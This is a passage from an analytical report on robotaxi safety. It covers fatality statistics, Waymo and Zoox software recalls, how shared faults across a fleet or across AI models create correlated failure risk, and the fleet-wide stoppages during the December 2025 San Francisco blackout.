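To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than people, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is m = ln(20)/λ = 2.996/0.0000000119, or about 252 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would probably have a lower rate than people.

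Each death raises the distance needed. The last column uses a stricter standard, based on Koopman's rough estimate in the Brookings article that unimpaired drivers drive about 200 million miles for each death.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed against 1.19 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed against unimpaired drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million | 599 million |
| 1 | 399 million | 949 million |
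| 2 | 529 million | 1,259 million |
| 3 | 652 million | 1,551 million |

Waymo passed 252 million miles in the first half of 2026. According to Zipper, its cars had been in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although neither was directly Waymo's fault. Even if each crash killed only one person and there were no more deaths by June 2026, 271 million miles is about half the distance required in the table.

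Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded from two deaths in 127 million miles that Waymo had a higher death rate than the average American driver. Two deaths are too few to support this conclusion. A fleet with the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would have two or more about 45% of the time.

Raifman's calculation also counts crashes differently for people and for Waymo. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. If both have human drivers, that counts as one crash in 200 miles, but if one belongs to a robotaxi fleet, the fleet's record shows one crash in 100 miles. This makes a fleet look worse than it is by a factor of about 1.8 for crashes in general, and probably by less for fatal crashes, because many of those involve only one vehicle. The table has the same bias, so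 its test is somewhat harder on fleets than it needs to be.

Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts the company can't yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about two billion miles. Waymo has also tested its software on simulated versions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a test built from human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

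### Why software updates complicate the count

The calculation assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing the software. Liu doubted whether it made sense to combine the records of versions 1.0 and 3.0. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight.

If Waymo did so, it might never collect enough miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas through the end of 2025. Six months later, the total for the same areas was 262.7 million, an increase of 92 million. At that pace, Waymo would need more than 16 months to drive 252 million miles. Its recall filings mention software releases dated August 20 and November 5, 2025, 11 weeks apart.

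Waymo replies that recent miles carry the most weight in the total because its fleet is growing, and about a third of the miles do come from the first half of 2026. It also notes that researchers routinely combine data from several manufacturers to judge a technology such as automatic emergency braking. These arguments support the pooled figure as a measure of past performance, but for the next software release, passengers have to trust the tests Waymo runs beforehand.

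Pooling matters much less for injury crashes because they are more common than deaths. At 0.67 per million miles and about 3.5 million miles a week, Waymo should have around 26 injury crashes in 11 weeks. A release that doubled the rate would produce about 52, far too many to be chance. But a release that doubled the risk of death could be replaced before the death count showed the increase.

### How much of the safety comes from uniformity

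Each of these crash studies compares Waymo's entire operation with human drivers, so none isolates the effect of uniformity. The two differ in many other ways. Waymo's software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and it keeps the car to the speed limit. The car's sensors also cover all directions.

Sobriety and attention alone could account for much of the difference. The Brookings article reports 42,795 US road deaths over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one every 75 million miles. If Koopman is right that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, eliminating impaired driving would cut deaths per mile by over 60%. That estimate may be too high, since the same article says drunk drivers are involved in 30% of deaths and high speeds in 22%.

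Newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's lower rate of insurance claims. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often have driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Robotaxis have probably benefited little from predicting one another so far, because they mostly meet human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes fell by 97%, and predicting other cars does little to prevent those. If predictability does make uniform fleets safer, the effect should grow as robotaxis make up more of the traffic.

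Cruise's cars also shared their software and couldn't get drunk, but their record shows that a uniform fleet is not necessarily safe. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. According to Brookings' summary, Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than Uber's and considerably lower than Cruise's, although the mileage was small. In October 2023, California withdrew Cruise's licence after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

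A direct test would need two driving systems with equally good records. Researchers could run single-system fleets and mixed fleets on the same streets and compare their crash rates. The operators would also have to fix faults equally quickly in both kinds of fleet, because being able to repair every car at once is itself a benefit of uniformity.

### One update and thousands of school-bus errors waiting to happen

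US companies must file a recall with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. For robotaxis, this usually means sending the same software update to every car, which the company has often done before it files the recall.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software had long had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update on August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

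Waymo had installed the release on most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known error came on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October and updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known error. The recall covered 3,067 cars, which had received 12 traffic citations for this fault but had not hit anyone.

Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses and refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the errors continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on January 12. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material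 improvement" since the update.

The January 12 case had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how the car stopped for the bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading children. Waymo can change its software or its instructions to staff, but the police would have to deal with the five drivers separately.

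### The freeway work-zone recall

Waymo's recall of June 2026 followed at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed freeway work zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. The exact number of cars in the recall was 3,871, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives this sequence:

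- **April 11 and 19:** Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures.
- **May 18:** Seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- **June 8:** Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.
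- **June 16 to 29:** Waymo updated the cars, and began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

The full repair took 79 days from the first incident. The April measures were not enough, apparently because they dealt mainly with planned closures. In May, the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The final update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected they might already be in a work zone.

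Seven errors in one day also show how a shared weakness can appear in many cars at once. But Waymo could respond just as quickly by keeping its entire fleet off freeways while engineers worked on the software. Neither the errors nor the response affects Waymo's main crash comparison, which covers only surface streets.

### Other recalls in 2025 and 2026

The table compares four recalls for which the dates of the first known error and the response are available.

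| Company and recall | Vehicles | Fault | Time from first known error to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | 56 days |
| Zoox, December 2025 | 332 | Crossing into oncoming lanes near junctions | About 115 days |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater | Restrictions the same day, permanent repair still pending in May |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones | 79 days |

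Zoox took at least two attempts to repair its robotaxi software. The first incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* is a wide right turn into the opposing lane on August 26, 2025, and the report covers software from before December 19. Particle.news' *Zoox Issues Voluntary Recall of Robotaxi Software Over Risky Intersection Maneuvers* lists 62 lane crossings and two software updates, one on November 7 and one in mid-December. Zoox reported no collisions from the fault.

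The flood recall began after floodwater washed an empty Waymo into a creek in San Antonio on April 20, 2026, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported. The car had detected the water and slowed down, but had not stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, keeping cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This quickly reduced the danger, but it didn't make the cars stop at deep water. An undated headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel's *Waymo issues software recall to make robotaxis safer around flooded roads* page says that Waymo paused service in four cities after cars repeatedly drove into floodwater. If the cars did so after April 20, the restrictions were not enough.

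In July 2026 Zoox recalled 105 cars because their software might not detect heavy smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) traces the recall to an empty car that encountered thick smoke at a fire on June 20. A week before the recall, the top US road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services.

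Several recalls in 2025 were smaller:

- **Zoox, March:** 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).
- **Zoox, early May:** 270 vehicles, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).
- **Waymo, May:** 1,212 driving systems, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The filing covers software from before a release in November 2024.
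- **Zoox, after a crash on May 8:** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* describes an e-scooter rider who hit a stopped Zoox and fell beside it. The car then started to move.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet is. In a chronology it gave to NHTSA, Zoox said it had not considered the faults behind its March recall to be safety defects and had already repaired them. It filed the recall partly for transparency. A company that reports minor faults may therefore have more recalls than one that doesn't.

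Crash rates, by contrast, miss faults that haven't yet hurt anyone and the disruption when many cars stop at once. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in Waymo's injury figures. But its potential harm grows with the fleet. At about 3.5 million miles a week, a fault that causes one error per million miles would cause about 28 errors during an eight-week repair. A fleet five times as large would make about 140 in that time, so Waymo would need to find and repair faults five times as fast to keep the number of errors from rising.

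## How does a shared fault change the risk, and do different systems fail separately?

A fleet's average fault rate doesn't show whether its cars fail one at a time or all together. Two fleets with the same average can therefore differ greatly in tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. Running several driving systems in a city should reduce that risk, but only if the systems tend to fail at different times.

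### A thousand cars with the same average

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given day. If the faults are independent, like flat tyres, one car stops per day on average. On 37% of days no car stops, and on another 37% exactly one does. Ten or more stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose the only fault is in software that all the cars share, so either all of them stop or none do. Each car still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, and an average of one car still stops per day. But the whole fleet now stops on one day in a thousand, or about once every 2.7 years.

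If each stopped car did the same harm however many others stopped, the two fleets would do equal harm in the long run. But suppose harm grows with the square of the number stopped, so that one car does 1 unit of harm and ten cars do 100. The expected harm is then the variance of the number stopped plus the square of its average. With independent faults, this is about 1 + 1 = 2 units per day. With the shared fault, the fleet does a million units of harm on one day in a thousand, which averages 1,000 per day.

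A uniform fleet may have fewer faults because there is only one system to test and repair, so the shared fault's rate is ten times lower in the last column of the table.

| Harm from n stopped cars | Independent faults, 1 in 1,000 | Shared fault, 1 in 1,000 | Shared fault, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| n to the power 1.5 | 1.4 | 32 | 3.2 |
| n² | 2 | 1,000 | 100 |

If harm is proportional to the number of stopped cars, the more reliable uniform fleet is ten times better. If harm grows with the square of that number, the uniform fleet is 50 times worse, and its fault rate would have to fall to one in 500,000 to break even. The tenfold improvement in reliability makes the uniform fleet better only if harm grows more slowly than about the number of stopped cars raised to the power 1.37.

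### Why stopped cars can do more harm together

Drivers can usually get round one stopped car on a road with two lanes in their direction. If a second car stops beside it, the two cars block the road. The number of pairs that could block the road grows with the square of the number of stopped cars per lane, so this kind of harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars, at least at first.

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, worked out the chance of a blockage. They had a cyberattack in mind, but the calculation is the same if a faulty update or a lost connection stops the cars. For a two-lane road of length L with n stopped cars in each lane, the chance is

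P(blocked) = 1 − [1 − (w/L)(2 − w/L)]^(n²)

Here w is 14 metres. If two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are closer together than this, measured between their centres, a third car can't weave between them. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a given pair leaves the road open, and there are n² pairs. For a road one kilometre long, the formula gives these results:

| Stopped cars per lane | Chance that the road is blocked |
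|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 12 | 98% |

On a two-lane road, doubling the number of stopped cars from one to two per lane makes a blockage about four times as likely. A three-lane road takes three cars to block, so the chance initially grows with the cube of the number of stopped cars. The growth later levels off because more cars do little harm on a road that is already closed. The square rule in the thousand-car example is therefore reasonable for moderate numbers of stopped cars but can overstate the harm from very large numbers.

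The formula closely matched both simulated traffic and recorded positions of real vehicles. Vivek and colleagues then applied it to a street map of Manhattan, blocking each street with a probability that depended on its length and number of lanes. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into separate pieces. That is roughly a tenth of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of all vehicles in moderately busy traffic. Below about 10 per kilometre of lane, people could still reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly every junction. Above 20, almost every road was blocked.

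Robotaxi fleets in 2026 are too small to split a whole city if all their cars stop at once. In simulations of Manhattan, more than 95% of street links stayed open with up to about 2,500 stopped cars. But stopped cars can cluster by chance, and in one simulation with 2,500 of them, over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked. If Waymo's estimated 1,200 cars in San Francisco all stopped, they would more likely paralyse a district than split the city.

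These figures leave out the queues that build up behind stopped cars, so they understate the disruption. But they assume that cars stop wherever they are and that nobody moves them. Cars that pulled over first would block fewer roads.

Dividing the cars between separate systems reduces the risk. The four largest manufacturers each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate a more than 40% chance that Manhattan's road network would break up if all of one manufacturer's cars stopped during rush hour. If 20 separate communication networks each served 5% of connected cars and one failed, the chance would be below 10%.

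### Why adding cars doesn't average out a shared fault

Insurers rely on independent losses averaging out over many customers. How well this works for a fleet depends on the correlation r between any two cars, which is 0 if their faults are independent and 1 if they always stop together.

Let s² be the variance of each car's outcome, which is 1 if the car stops and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances between all pairs. For N cars, there are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

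[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs²

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second doesn't contain N, so adding cars doesn't reduce it. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping, s² is about 0.001. The table shows the day-to-day standard deviation of the share of the fleet that stops.

| Cars in the fleet | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.33% | 3.2% |
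| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between cars severely limits averaging in a large fleet. If each pair of cars has correlation r, N cars average out only as well as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.01, a thousand cars are equivalent to about 91 independent cars, and no fleet of any size can do better than 1/r = 100.

The absolute harm also grows quickly with fleet size. If harm follows the square rule and r is 0.01, doubling the fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 cars nearly quadruples the expected harm, from about 12 units per day to 46.

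### Separating shared causes from individual ones

Most real fleets have both kinds of fault. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants and other systems with backup equipment often use the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. It divides each component's failure probability p into a fraction β, from causes that disable every component at once, and a fraction 1 − β, from causes that affect only that component. Two components then both fail with a probability of about

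βp + (1 − β)²p²

If p is 0.001 and β is 10%, this is about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for independent components. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation r. Applied to the thousand cars, with harm growing as the square, the model gives:

| Share of faults that are common (β) | Whole fleet stops about once in | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically never | 2 |
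| 0.1% | 2,700 years | 3 |
| 1% | 270 years | 12 |
| 10% | 27 years | 102 |
| 100% | 2.7 years | 1,000 |

If only one fault in a thousand is shared, expected harm is 50% higher than if none were. An operator couldn't measure a share that small from its own records. Even a fleet with a β of 1% would probably run for decades without a complete stop, and its record would look much like that of a fleet with independent faults.

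The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause stops either every car or none. Suppose instead that cars stop only in heavy rain, which falls on one day in eleven and gives each car a 1.1% chance of stopping. Each car still stops on one day in a thousand, the correlation is still 0.01 and the expected harm is still 12. But about eleven cars stop on a rainy day, and more than 30 almost never do, whereas with a β of 1% all 1,000 occasionally stop at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for AI models, too, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. An operator therefore has to look for causes that could reach the whole fleet, such as updates and network connections.

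### Separately written programs

The simplest way to avoid a fault common to all 1,000 cars is to run more than one driving system, as Salesky favoured. If two systems each run 500 cars, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault, expected harm falls from 1,000 to about 500.

Backup hardware works well partly because parts can wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this independence can't be assumed for software, whose faults are design mistakes. By the mid-1980s, engineers nevertheless relied on separately written programs in critical systems. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. This protects against a mistake in one program but not the same mistake in both.

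*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two US universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

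The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if programs with these failure rates had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

Diversity still helped a great deal. The average program failed on 702 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were about 50 times rarer than single ones, but would have been about 1,900 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model's terms, a program shared roughly 2% of its failures with any given other program.

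About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder, and they didn't think the specification was to blame. The shared faults they examined all involved students from both universities.

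The programs had at most 1,004 lines and most of the students had little professional experience, so the 2% figure may not apply to driving software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that separate versions were useless. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes every version, though, the versions may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

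### Neural networks that see the same things

A driving system also recognises objects with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. RSS relies on two independent sensing systems to make up for each other's errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested small image-recognition networks of the time to see how independent they were of one another.

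They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training images, designs and methods of setting the starting values. Every network received the same number of images. The researchers then measured the correlation between the two networks' errors:

- **Same training images:** 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs.
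- **Separate training images:** 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs.
- **Different views of the same object:** about 0.25, in a further test in which five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle.

Changing the networks' design or starting values made almost no difference, so two companies could use quite different networks and still share most of their errors. Giving the networks different views of the same digit helped most, although each network was also less accurate in that test. Cameras, lidar (laser sensors) and radar differ more than two views of one digit, so their errors could be less correlated, but these experiments didn't test them.

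Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to avoid each other's errors. A mild version lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A stronger version lowered the correlation below 0.3 but cut the average accuracy of the single networks from 91% to about 72%.

With correlations this high, a backup helps little. If two networks each miss a pedestrian with probability p, both miss with a probability of about ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p is one in 1,000, independent networks would both miss one pedestrian in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, they would both miss about 11 in a million, and with a correlation of 0.6, about 600 in a million. At 0.6, the second network would prevent only 40% of the first one's misses. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation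 is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

High correlations between systems' errors would also weaken the case for using several driving systems in one city. The next table shows the expected harm per day under the square rule if the thousand cars are divided equally between systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping all its own cars.

| Number of systems | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.6 |
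|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 625 | 800 |
| 10 | 101 | 326 | 640 |

Using ten independent systems reduces harm about as much as cutting a single system's fault rate tenfold. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, ten systems reduce harm by less than half. However, nobody has measured the correlation between whole-fleet stoppages at different companies. It could be much lower than in image recognition, where some pictures are hard for any network.

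### Language models from different companies

Much more data exists for language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The evidence suggests that models from different companies can also share vulnerabilities.

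Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

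Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. If this continues, competing systems could become less independent as they improve.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, though, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people choose those too. The study measured whether two models made the same mistake, not how often both were wrong. For a robotaxi fleet, how often both are wrong matters more, because two cars that stop for different reasons still block the road.

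Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula used for the fleet, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A panel with one model from each developer did no better. Human panels were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent votes, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors.

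A few unusually hard problems matter more as the number of models grows. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Some of these could be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking, which would count against every model at once. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, presumably because at least one usually guessed right, but they all failed on 12.7% when they had to write their own answers.

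Choosing models from different families doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, on whether statements were true. Simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

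This happened partly because the models made many errors. If two models are each wrong a fifth of the time, they will often be wrong together by chance, so improving their accuracy matters as much as making them different. Correlation still matters for cars. If two systems each fail in one case in 1,000, chance alone makes them fail together in only one case in a million, but a correlation of just 0.01 adds about ten more joint failures per million cases.

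### What shared training data make unavoidable

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether engineers with only one dataset can still train several models that rarely fail together. They used mathematical proofs, not experiments, and found that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one road recording in 10,000 shows a certain unusual vehicle, and a model can learn to recognise it from a single example. A dataset of 10,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, every model trained on it will lack the example, and retraining with different random settings won't supply it. With 50,000 recordings, that chance falls to 0.7%. In general, reducing the risk of a joint failure to γ can require enlarging the dataset by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

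Pooling records of rare events, as proposed, would make each company less likely to lack the unusual vehicle without making it more likely that they all lack it. Suppose three companies have 10,000 recordings each. If they keep them separate, each has a 37% chance of lacking the vehicle, and the chance that all three lack it is 0.37³, or about 5%. If they pool them, the chance that the joint dataset lacks it is also about 5%, so each company's own chance falls from 37% to 5%. The companies' models may still grow more alike in other ways, as the Wuppertal networks did when they had the same training images.

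Other errors come from random choices during training, such as a network's starting values. If a different random choice would usually have given the right answer, engineers can train several models on the same data and expect them to fail together much less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, the chance that all k models are wrong shrinks exponentially as k grows. One condition is that the model's answer rarely depends on which sample of data it learned from when the random choices are fixed. Methods that guarantee this can need a lot of data, so dividing a large dataset between the models is often more practical. But the Wuppertal networks barely benefited from different starting values, and even those trained on separate images shared many errors.

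Developers often adapt a large pretrained model to their own task, which adds another shared cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pretrained model has a weakness that makes each model adapted from it wrong half the time in some situation. Without the weakness, each adapted model is wrong 1% of the time. If three developers start from separate pretrained models, their adapted models will all be wrong together about 0.02% of the time. If they start from the same one, that rises to about 1.25%, roughly 60 times as often, even if they do all their later work separately.

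## What has happened when whole robotaxi fleets stopped at once?

On at least three evenings since December 2025, large numbers of robotaxis in a single city have stopped at once. In San Francisco, a power cut left Waymo's cars waiting for answers from remote staff. In Wuhan, at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in traffic, and neither Baidu nor the authorities seem to have published the cause. In July 2026, Waymo's cars sat in a holiday traffic jam in San Francisco until some apparently ran out of power. The cars in each fleet shared remote staff, a network and their operator's plans as well as driving software, and these can fail in different ways.

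### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

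The timeline below draws on Waymo's 2026 filing to the state regulator and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters sent to the substation, where they find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
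| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance sent out, which a stalled Waymo then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | City receives the largest number of reports about stalled robotaxis |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

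The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A small team is enough as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 assistants each take one minute to answer a request, and 800 cars are on the road. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and most of the assistants are free. If each car needs help after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. They can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 11.4 minutes and stands still for 6.4 of them.

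Apart from the team size of 70, these figures are invented, and Waymo has not said how many of the 70 were on duty. But they show why the trouble could begin suddenly after hours of fairly normal driving. In this example, the staff can keep up until each car needs help more than about once every ten minutes of driving, after which waits grow quickly.

Experts initially suspected a different cause. The blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, so the cars might have lost contact with remote staff. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith listed two more possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account points to an overloaded queue, but nobody outside the company has published data that would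 confirm this or rule out some loss of signal.

The backlog doesn't explain every stalled car. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* reports that the city's 311 line received its first complaint about a stationary Waymo at around 2:30 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. The car was at a junction where the light had gone dark. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours, which may be true of the fleet overall but not of each car.

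### 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars

According to Waymo's filing, its robotaxis stopped 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 of them drove in the affected area during those hours, so each stopped almost twice on average. The county transportation authority, the SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stoppages rather than cars. Axios put Waymo's entire San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars.

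The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of the 1,593 stoppages had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. It also says it can't always tell whether the car needed help unless an expert reviews the case. If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about 23 for every 100 signals crossed. The true rate was probably lower, because some stoppages had other causes.

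After more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by the SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way.

The total is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets, because that depends on how long they stood still. If each stoppage lasted two minutes, the stoppages added up to 53 hours, or an average of about five stationary cars at any moment between noon and 11 p.m. If they averaged ten minutes and half of them fell between 5 and 7 p.m., an average of about 66 cars would have been stationary at any moment in those two hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The city can't work it out because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed data it gives the state.

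### Delays to ambulances, fire engines and buses

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Seven involved a Waymo blocking a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The true number was probably higher, since city staff were too busy to record every incident.

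Fire department records describe three cases. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. The ambulance that left at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire in Chinatown and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area, but a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue and delayed one of the crews. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after that warning.

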